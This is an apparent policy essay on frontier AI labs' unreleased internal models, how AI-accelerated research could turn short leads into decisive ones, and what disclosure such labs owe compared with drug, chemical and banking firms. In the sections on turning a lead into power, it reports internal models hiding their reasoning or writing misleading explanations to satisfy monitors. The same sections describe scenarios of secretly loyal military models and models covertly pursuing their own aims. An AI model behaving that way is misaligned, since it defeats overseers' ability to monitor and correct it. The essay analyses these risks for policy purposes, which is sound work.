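Anthropic held back its Mythos model between February and June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to an October post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A data leak revealed the model in late March, and Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that on April 7 the company announced a preview for selected technology and security companies, because it considered the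 model's ability to find and exploit security flaws too dangerous for general release. Although the public was months behind Anthropic, its closest rival apparently wasn't, since the same article cites a source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar model.

The gap between a company's internal and released models is easy to confuse with its lead over rivals. If three companies each withhold an equally good model that is far ahead of anything the public has, none of them has a decisive lead. The three can still check each other, but a legislature or regulator that sees only released models may have trouble checking any of them.

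Some evidence about unreleased models comes from the companies themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Employees used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the report called it a "noticeable improvement" for many tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell. It also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability. A company whose tests miss such gains may not know how large its lead is.

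Outsiders can check mathematical results. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of them from an unreleased model and warned that those without a computer-checked proof might contain errors. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic later cut the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and Google began producing new proofs too. Because three companies published such results in one autumn, it seems unlikely that any of them was years ahead in mathematics. But the companies chose what to publish and when, and one with a similar advance in hacking would have less reason to publicize it.

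The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building filters against misuse, designing interfaces and training the model to make slides. New models may also become unpopular as they replace workers, and a company might keep them internal to avoid a political reaction. Selling the current model also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. Patel would therefore bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days.

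His account of the incentives leaves out Anthropic's contractual commitments of nearly $900 billion, which it can't pay with a model it doesn't sell. Anthropic's customers will also leave if OpenAI releases something better and Anthropic doesn't respond. A developer could meet both pressures by selling a model just good enough to keep its customers while using a better one itself. Mills reports that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only and selling outsiders products for particular fields such as science.

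### How a speed-up becomes a lead

A four-month lead isn't decisive in itself, but it could become decisive if AI makes the leading company's research much faster, because the company would then get more done in those months than its rivals.

Suppose a developer makes progress *g* times as fast as its rivals for *T* months. It gets through *gT* months of progress at their pace while they get through *T*, so its lead grows by

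(*g* − 1) × *T* months.

| Speed relative to rivals | Lead gained in 3 months | Lead gained in 6 months | Lead gained in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 54 months | 108 months |

A company that progresses twice as fast as its rivals for six months gains a six-month lead, roughly the current gap between American and Chinese models. At ten times the speed, it gains 54 months. OpenAI released GPT-3, which struggled to add five-digit numbers, in June 2020. The full version of o1, released 54 months later in December 2024, could solve most problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics competition.

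The table leaves out the speed-up that rivals will also get once their own models are good enough. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its AI becomes able to speed up research tenfold. In the three months its rivals need to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. From then on, everyone moves ten times as fast, so the lead stays at 30 months of old-pace progress. Rivals can now make that much progress in three months, so in calendar time the lead is still three months.

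This considerably weakens the argument from short leads. Even if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, one of them could be two and a half years ahead at the 2024 pace of progress. Patel makes the same point about the internal-external gap, because a given number of months represents more capability when progress is faster. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on what the company could do with it in three months.

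The lead would also have grown before most of the secrets Mansfield studied would have leaked. If rivals learned of the tenfold speed-up after a year, and couldn't achieve it without that knowledge, they would be another nine years behind at the old pace. This is unlikely, because several companies are already trying to automate their research and, if they succeeded, wouldn't need to learn about the speed-up from a rival.

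### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The available evidence suggests that *g* is much closer to 2 than to 10, and perhaps below 2. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it hadn't found a sustained twofold speed-up in its progress. Later evidence suggests a higher value. In its August risk report, Anthropic noted faster progress in AI's ability to do research, and in September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. By November, METR had estimated that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace of research, and Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

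These figures compare Anthropic with its own past. The table's *g*, which compares a company with its rivals, is probably smaller because OpenAI and Google also use AI in their research. If Anthropic doubled its past speed and OpenAI reached 1.8 times its own, Anthropic would gain only about a tenth of a month on OpenAI each month.

Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so they may be too high.

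If AI does a fraction *f* of a project instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. At 26%, that is about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would take 90%, and going from 90% to 95% would double the speed again. The calculation is crude because it treats a share of the work as an equal share of the time and ignores the help that Claude gives with work it doesn't lead. But it shows why a company's research might speed up only slightly for years and then very quickly.

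People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but employees' impressions are still weak evidence of how much AI speeds up their work. Outsiders have little other evidence unless a developer shares its records.

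### Whether the speed-up could feed itself

For *g* to reach 10, AI would probably have to do nearly all of the research, and its improvements would have to keep speeding up later ones. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, has argued that this could happen even without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) gives the basic model.

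If AI does all of a company's research, and the company finds a way to run its models with half the computing power, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips to look for the next improvement. But that improvement will be harder to find, because the researchers have already found the easy ones. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

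In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

- When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades.
- When *r* is 1, each takes the same time.
- When *r* is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

So whether *r* is above or below 1 matters a great deal. Researchers have estimated it from the history of particular kinds of software, such as image recognition and chess programs, and have got results on both sides of 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a middle value of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years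 into one. Both estimates assume that AI has already automated the research, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both depend heavily on their own judgment.

Critics doubt that a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, is what limits AI progress. Testing a new idea about training requires chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to use them. Experiments also take time. Suppose a typical project takes one week of thinking and coding, then three weeks of training a model to test the idea. If AI reduced the first week to nothing, the project would still take three weeks, so the work would go only a third faster.

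Forethought's researchers reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they could choose more promising ideas, make fewer mistakes, stop failed runs early and learn more from small models. Each experiment also needs fewer chips as software becomes more efficient. These points are sensible, but small experiments sometimes mislead, and a company may have to try a method at full size to learn that it fails there.

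In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily a developer can make up for a shortage of computing power with more research labor. In one version of their model, it can do so easily, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, it can hardly do so at all. The data didn't show which version was right.

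If the critics are right about chips, the other claims of the parity view also become more plausible, because a lead would depend mostly on computing power, which outsiders can see and rivals can buy. If Forethought is right, a company could pull ahead through better software without visibly changing its data centers. Anyone who is sure that nobody could hide a decisive lead is therefore assuming an answer to an open question in economics. That assumption may well be safe for the next year, when *g* is probably small, but it is much less safe for the period after AI has automated most research, and nobody can say with confidence when that will be.

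### From a lead to power

A company that did get far ahead would still have to turn its lead into power over other people, and it isn't obvious how. In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe the first steps. Automated research helps the leading company get further ahead, which gives it a reason to keep its best systems for itself and say little about them. They warn that the company could then accumulate power without anyone outside detecting or limiting it, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

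*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains the later steps. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three ways a small group might exploit such AI. The group could replace people with AI systems that obey only its leader. It could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government or the army later uses. Or it could keep to itself AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, weapons design or strategic planning.

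A hidden loyalty is perhaps the most worrying of these, because the company wouldn't need any force of its own. If it supplied the model that controlled a country's military drones, and had trained the model to follow the company's orders in an emergency, it could use the army's drones. This would work only if the army's testers missed the hidden loyalty, which they might if the company was years ahead of them.

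The company might not really control its lead, either. Stix and colleagues discuss models that secretly pursue their own aims while doing research inside a developer, gaining access and resources. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. This behavior falls far short of a takeover, but it means that a company's good intentions don't settle how its lead will be used.

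Skeptics find these scenarios far-fetched because governments would still have armies and police, courts that can freeze a company's assets, and the power to cut off its electricity. A developer's data centers are enormous buildings in known places, and it depends on chips from factories it doesn't own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that capability differs from power, and that society can stop AI systems from gaining power even as they become more capable.

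The American monopoly on atomic bombs offers the skeptics some support. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the bomb, and everyone knew it, yet the Soviet Union still helped communist governments take control of much of Eastern Europe. If a four-year nuclear monopoly didn't let one government dictate to another, a few months' lead in software may not let a company dictate to anyone. The analogy has limits, since the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them after the war, and AI might do the work of an intelligence agency, which a bomb can't.

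The skeptics are probably right about a company that acts alone and openly against its government. Their argument is weaker when the company has allies in the government, because the army and the courts may not oppose it. Davidson and colleagues take this possibility seriously and include heads of state among the people who might misuse a lead. A government may also hesitate to shut down a company whose models protect its networks or run its supply lines. This dependence could grow through ordinary contracts that nobody has reason to hide.

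The government also has to know when to act. In June 2026, the Commerce Department could order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models because it knew they existed. An official who knew only about the public models wouldn't have known to issue an order about Model 2, and couldn't have judged from satellite images or an anonymous quotation whether it was three or thirty months ahead.

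## The case that frontier developers owe more

Officials can't restrict a model they don't know about, and voters can't ask them to, so both depend on the developer for information. People who think frontier developers owe more disclosure than other companies start from this dependence. They argue that a company that exposes strangers to a serious danger owes them an account of it when only the company can see how serious the danger is. Some want developers to publish that account, while others would have them give it in confidence to regulators or outside evaluators.

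### Risks that outsiders can't see or price

People usually protect themselves from a risky business by refusing to deal with it, buying insurance or suing it. These methods work badly against the worst risks of AI. Refusing to use Claude won't protect anyone from a virus that Claude helped someone else design. Insurers set premiums using records of past losses, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. And a lawsuit can take only what the company owns, which may not cover the damage.

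Suppose an unreleased model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected cost of $10 billion a year. A developer worth $1.5 trillion (roughly Anthropic's value when it listed its shares, according to Hot Air) can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $1.5 billion a year. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $5 billion a year to remove the danger, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion a year in expected damage. Outsiders who knew the odds could demand that it take the precaution.

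Governments also make decisions that depend on what unreleased models can do, such as how urgently hospitals should secure their networks or whether to slow AI research. A developer may know the relevant facts months before anyone else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The company says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Anthropic therefore has information that others would need to judge it, and it decides what to share unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

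Developers' own warnings strengthen the case. A company that keeps building a product it says could kill a great many people can't easily claim that its test results concern no one else. Skeptics reply that the warnings are marketing, but Anthropic repeated them in its prospectus, at some legal risk. And if the danger is exaggerated, the test results would help to show it.

A defender of parity can say, as the discussion of Heath suggested, that every company has the same duty to reveal hidden dangers to the people it endangers. Frontier developers could still owe more under that duty, because it requires more from companies that create more hidden dangers, just as a single rate of income tax takes more from people who earn more. The duty covers only what people need to know about the danger, so it doesn't entitle rivals to learn a developer's training methods.

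### Fifteen questions about internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list 15 disclosures. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. This includes models that the public can also buy.

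| Subject | What the developer would disclose | What it could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; their scores on tests of skills useful for automating AI research; their share of the computing power spent on running models internally; how their abilities differ from those of public models, for example in hacking | Detailed computing figures and, for a short time, which family a new model belongs to |
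| Use | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training of frontier models a human expert reviews, and how | Exactly where models fit into the company's work, and details of their autonomy |
| Safety measures | What measures exist; how the developer has tried to defeat them; how models score on tests for misaligned or hard-to-monitor behavior | Details that would help someone evade the monitoring |
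| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; what rules and reporting channels employees have; which worrying behaviors the developer watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues would start with four of these because they think the benefits are large and the burden small. The four are the behaviors a developer watches for and its planned responses, the difference in ability between its internal and public models, its safety measures, and the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. A report published only when a model is released could miss research that never leads to a product.

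The share of changes that experts review is perhaps the most useful item to disclose. If it fell from 80% to 20% in six months, the public would learn that people were becoming less involved in producing the next model, while rivals would learn little about how it is made. The number could mislead, since an expert might approve a thousand lines of code after a glance. Developers would therefore also have to describe how the reviews work.

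Until researchers know more about the risks of each disclosure, Charnock and colleagues would leave the hardest decision to developers, who would choose which details to publish and which to give to regulators or evaluators. They also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose a false claim. This is too optimistic, because a developer with alarming results has the most to gain from understating them, and a false claim will go undetected as long as nobody outside the company can see the evidence.

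Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could game any risk report, however it is specified. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework in October that would legally require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, and would give the federal government a closer view of that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). California already receives regular summaries of catastrophic risk from companies' internal use of AI, but a company could describe that risk without saying how much of its research is now done by AI.

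### Whether disclosure changes anything

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. Legislators like it because it costs the government little and few people oppose it. But most people don't read privacy policies or mortgage documents, don't understand them if they do, and rarely change their behavior as a result.

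The evidence for a well-known disclosure success is also weaker than it seemed. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, and that admissions then fell just as much in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

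Disclosure can make people behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict of interest exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. A developer that has warned everyone about its models might likewise feel freer to take risks with them. Charnock and colleagues mention a related danger, that a company that must publish its findings may stop looking so hard for problems.

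These findings count most heavily against disclosures that ask ordinary people to protect themselves. Someone who reads an AI risk report can't avoid the risk the way a diner can avoid a restaurant. The report's effect depends on people who can change what the developer does, such as legislators, insurers and AI safety specialists. There are far fewer of them, and reading such reports is part of their job.

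There is some evidence that specialists use what they learn. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and America found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards when the companies let them examine non-public versions, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. In these cases, described by Charnock and colleagues, the testers had access to the systems themselves and the developers wanted the flaws fixed, so the cases don't show that a published report would change the behavior of a company that didn't want to change.

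Representative Greg Casar thinks neither disclosure nor a slowdown in AI development is enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. But a ban would also need disclosure, because someone has to find out whether a model inside a company has become that powerful.

### Releasing the model instead of describing it

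Amodei had proposed a waiting period, and Patel suggested amending it so that a model must spend 90 days in public use before it helps to build its successor. This would avoid the problem of checking a company's reports, because anyone could test the model.

He expects this to help developers improve alignment, alert the public and governments to what is coming, keep power from concentrating inside the leading company, and make the race less intense. Users would find faults that the developer's testers had missed, and the developer could correct them before the model helped shape its successor. The developer could also earn money from the model while it waited.

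Patel responds to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such models are also too dangerous to use for building their successors. If a company's monitoring can't catch a user making a biological weapon, he argues, it can't be relied on to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. He thinks the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting AI improve itself.

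This argument is right about models that might act against their developer, but less convincing about misuse. If one person in a million wants to build a weapon, a product with 500 million users has about 500 users who do, while a company with 5,000 employees probably has none. So a model that never pursues aims of its own could be safe enough for the company's researchers but too easy for a malicious customer to exploit. Patel could reply that the company should improve its safeguards until both internal and public use are safe, but that might delay valuable research, including safety research, because of a danger the research doesn't create.

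Patel would let developers take time to build safeguards before release, and says it might be sensible for public models to refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it. Rivals could still try to distill the new model's other abilities. Under his rule, outsiders could also test the model but wouldn't learn how the developer uses it. They might see that it writes excellent code and still not know whether it had written 10% or 90% of its successor's code.

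### Amodei's five principles

The outline for legislation that Amodei published in November 2026 gives confidential disclosure a larger role. According to Hot Air's summary, developers would have to assess risks, share sensitive material in confidence, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

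His other two principles limit speed. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, probably with narrow exceptions for safety work. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate protection. To enforce these rules, the agency would have to know when each model finished training and what it could do. Anthropic itself plans to test a shorter, 14-day waiting period, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

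Trade-secret law already allows some confidential disclosure. America's Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities or the public in the public interest. It also protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the general public interest. The American protection doesn't cover every AI danger, because a developer can get an alarming test result without breaking any law. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

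### Whether large developers are writing the rules for themselves

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for instance by keeping competitors out. Critics of Amodei's proposals suspect Anthropic of doing the same. Their complaint goes beyond Sacks's worry about fixed costs, because a company that helps write the rules can also influence which companies the rules cover and who enforces them.

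Hot Air objects that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The website puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷, and notes that California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If these figures are right, the draft would cover models trained with 1% as much computation as today's frontier models. Amodei says that the rules Anthropic supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies, but a threshold this low doesn't fit that description well. Legislators could raise the threshold, or tie it to the largest recent training runs to keep it current.

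Calvin worried that Anthropic's draft would be too lenient on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. A bill could burden small companies and still protect large ones from stricter states. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for negligence.

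Hot Air also claims that Anthropic and its associates built or funded nearly all the organizations able to evaluate frontier models. The article exaggerates, partly through gossip about evaluators' private lives, but there are few qualified evaluators and many know people at the companies. Anthropic's June framework would partly address this by requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer. The Decoder reports that the framework would also set up a system to rate and assign evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

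A disclosure rule can serve the public even when a company supports it out of self-interest. If a rule forces a careless developer to reveal an accident, the public benefits along with rivals such as Anthropic. Suspicion of a company's motives is more useful when it leads people to examine particular clauses, such as one that sets a low threshold or lets a company pick its own examiner.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

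In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals.

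Both companies disputed or qualified this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

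Redaction rules are hard to set in advance because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model much better at research but also teaches it to hide its reasoning. The developer could reasonably want to keep the method secret, but readers who didn't know the method couldn't judge whether the problem was likely to return in later models or appear at other companies.

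More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, and security researchers often give software companies about 90 days. But if the company can keep extending the deadline, the delay becomes a form of control over the findings.

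Anthropic settled its terms with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

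Most of Anthropic's other evaluators start with less access. The company is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier. Expanding access gradually protects Anthropic from unreliable evaluators, but it also gives new ones a reason to please the company, which will decide whether they move up.

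### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its first assessments in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessments as independent evaluations of its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the phrase "employee-like access" in September, but the assessments are narrower than that. METR will first study misaligned behavior in one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests detect behavior such as deception.

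Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, under terms that cover disagreements over what to publish. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

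These terms are better than a secret veto, but they don't help with problems Apollo never hears about. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and selects the employees its assessors may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

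Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also quoted three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. They said the new arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Former employees may have a grievance, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to fire them, but employees who saw colleagues fired that way may be reluctant to tell an assessor anything awkward.

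### What the public has to take on trust

Confidential disclosure informs officials and evaluators, but leaves everyone else to rely on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows how much trust this can require. It examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how employees used AI. Anthropic published only summaries of these, and METR noted that it hadn't reviewed whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. By contrast, when METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them.

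The second kind of review is much more useful to outsiders because they learn whether someone with no stake in the secret thought the company had a good reason to keep it. But evaluators have an interest in being invited back. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and got more complete records only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that they had drafted and redacted the report partly out of fear that it would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

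A law could remove much of this pressure by requiring developers to grant access and letting an agency assign the evaluators, so that no company could punish an unwelcome report by choosing someone else next time. The law wouldn't guarantee that the agency was trustworthy. Officials may want a developer's best models for their own purposes, or may have praised the developer in public and not want to admit a mistake.

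The public can guard against this if it receives some information directly. Amodei's outline would make serious incidents public even where the technical evidence stayed confidential. A developer could also publish the rough difference between its internal and public models, and the share of its research that AI does. Evaluators would check the evidence for both. Voters would still have to trust the evaluators about the details, but they could ask why the government had done nothing if the gap between models doubled.

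## Which other companies are the right comparison

People who say that frontier AI developers owe no more disclosure than other companies need to specify which companies, because some industries disclose much more than others. Drug makers and chemical plants disclose a great deal that a software firm could keep private. Since the 1860s, American banks have also had outside examiners who can read their confidential records, a practice that is new to AI.

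People who compare AI companies with "other companies" usually seem to mean software firms, which can release a product without anyone's permission and keep most of what they know about it secret. Even for software, the law is getting stricter. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices, from September 2026, to alert government cybersecurity teams within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The alerts go to these teams rather than to the public because publishing an unfixed flaw would help more attackers use it.

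### Drug makers

A drug company must start disclosing information about a new drug years before it can sell it. Before testing the drug on people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan, then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. If a participant has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must tell the FDA within 15 days, or within 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. To get the drug approved, it must submit full reports of its studies and details of how it makes the drug.

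The FDA must keep drug manufacturing methods secret, but the public gets information about the trials. Under a 2007 law, companies must register most trials after the first small safety stage on a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must generally post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the main data, though they can delay this for an unapproved drug. Rivals can therefore see what a company is testing and, eventually, whether it worked. Companies still fund drug research, but this openness harms them less than it would harm AI developers, because patents protect most new drugs but few training methods.

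Doctors were badly informed when drug companies reported trial results only to the regulator. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) examined 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and 11 more appeared in articles that Turner's team thought made them look positive. Anyone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

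The public register hasn't fully solved this, because many companies and universities ignore the deadlines. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of trials with results due had reported them on time. The FDA had not yet fined anyone for missing a deadline.

### Chemical plants

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. About six months later, a similar leak occurred at a plant in West Virginia, according to *More on EPCRA* (2021), a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Under the act, plants must tell local emergency planners and the fire department which hazardous chemicals they hold. Manufacturers must also report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the EPA publishes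 the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

The Act treats trade secrets more strictly than most laws do. As EPA's *Chapter 6. EPCRA Section 322* (2022) explains, a company may withhold only a chemical's specific identity, and must still disclose its general class. It has to give the EPA the real name and show that

- it has kept the identity confidential and will continue to,
- no other law makes the identity public,
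- disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position, and
- rivals couldn't readily work out the identity by reverse engineering.

Anyone can petition the EPA to reject a company's claim that a chemical's identity is secret. The company can't make that claim when it reports an emergency release. Doctors and nurses also have a right to learn the chemical's identity. Even if the name stays secret, officials must tell anyone who asks how the chemical affects people's health.

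SB 53 also makes AI developers justify redactions in their published documents. But they keep the unredacted versions themselves, so no official routinely checks whether those justifications are true. Under a rule like the chemical one, a developer whose new training method taught a model to hide its reasoning could keep the method secret from the public, but it would have to give the method to a regulator and tell the public that the model hides its reasoning.

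### Banks

Bank examiners have more access than any other regulator discussed here, but the public sees very little of what they find. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners work on site all year. They can read loan files and internal memos and question employees, and the bank can't refuse by claiming a trade secret. The examiners rate the bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market movements.

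Neither a bank nor its examiners may publish the bank's rating or the examiners' report. Regulators fear that if a bad rating leaked, depositors would withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have been saved. The public gets quarterly accounts and any formal enforcement orders. Banks must also notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident.

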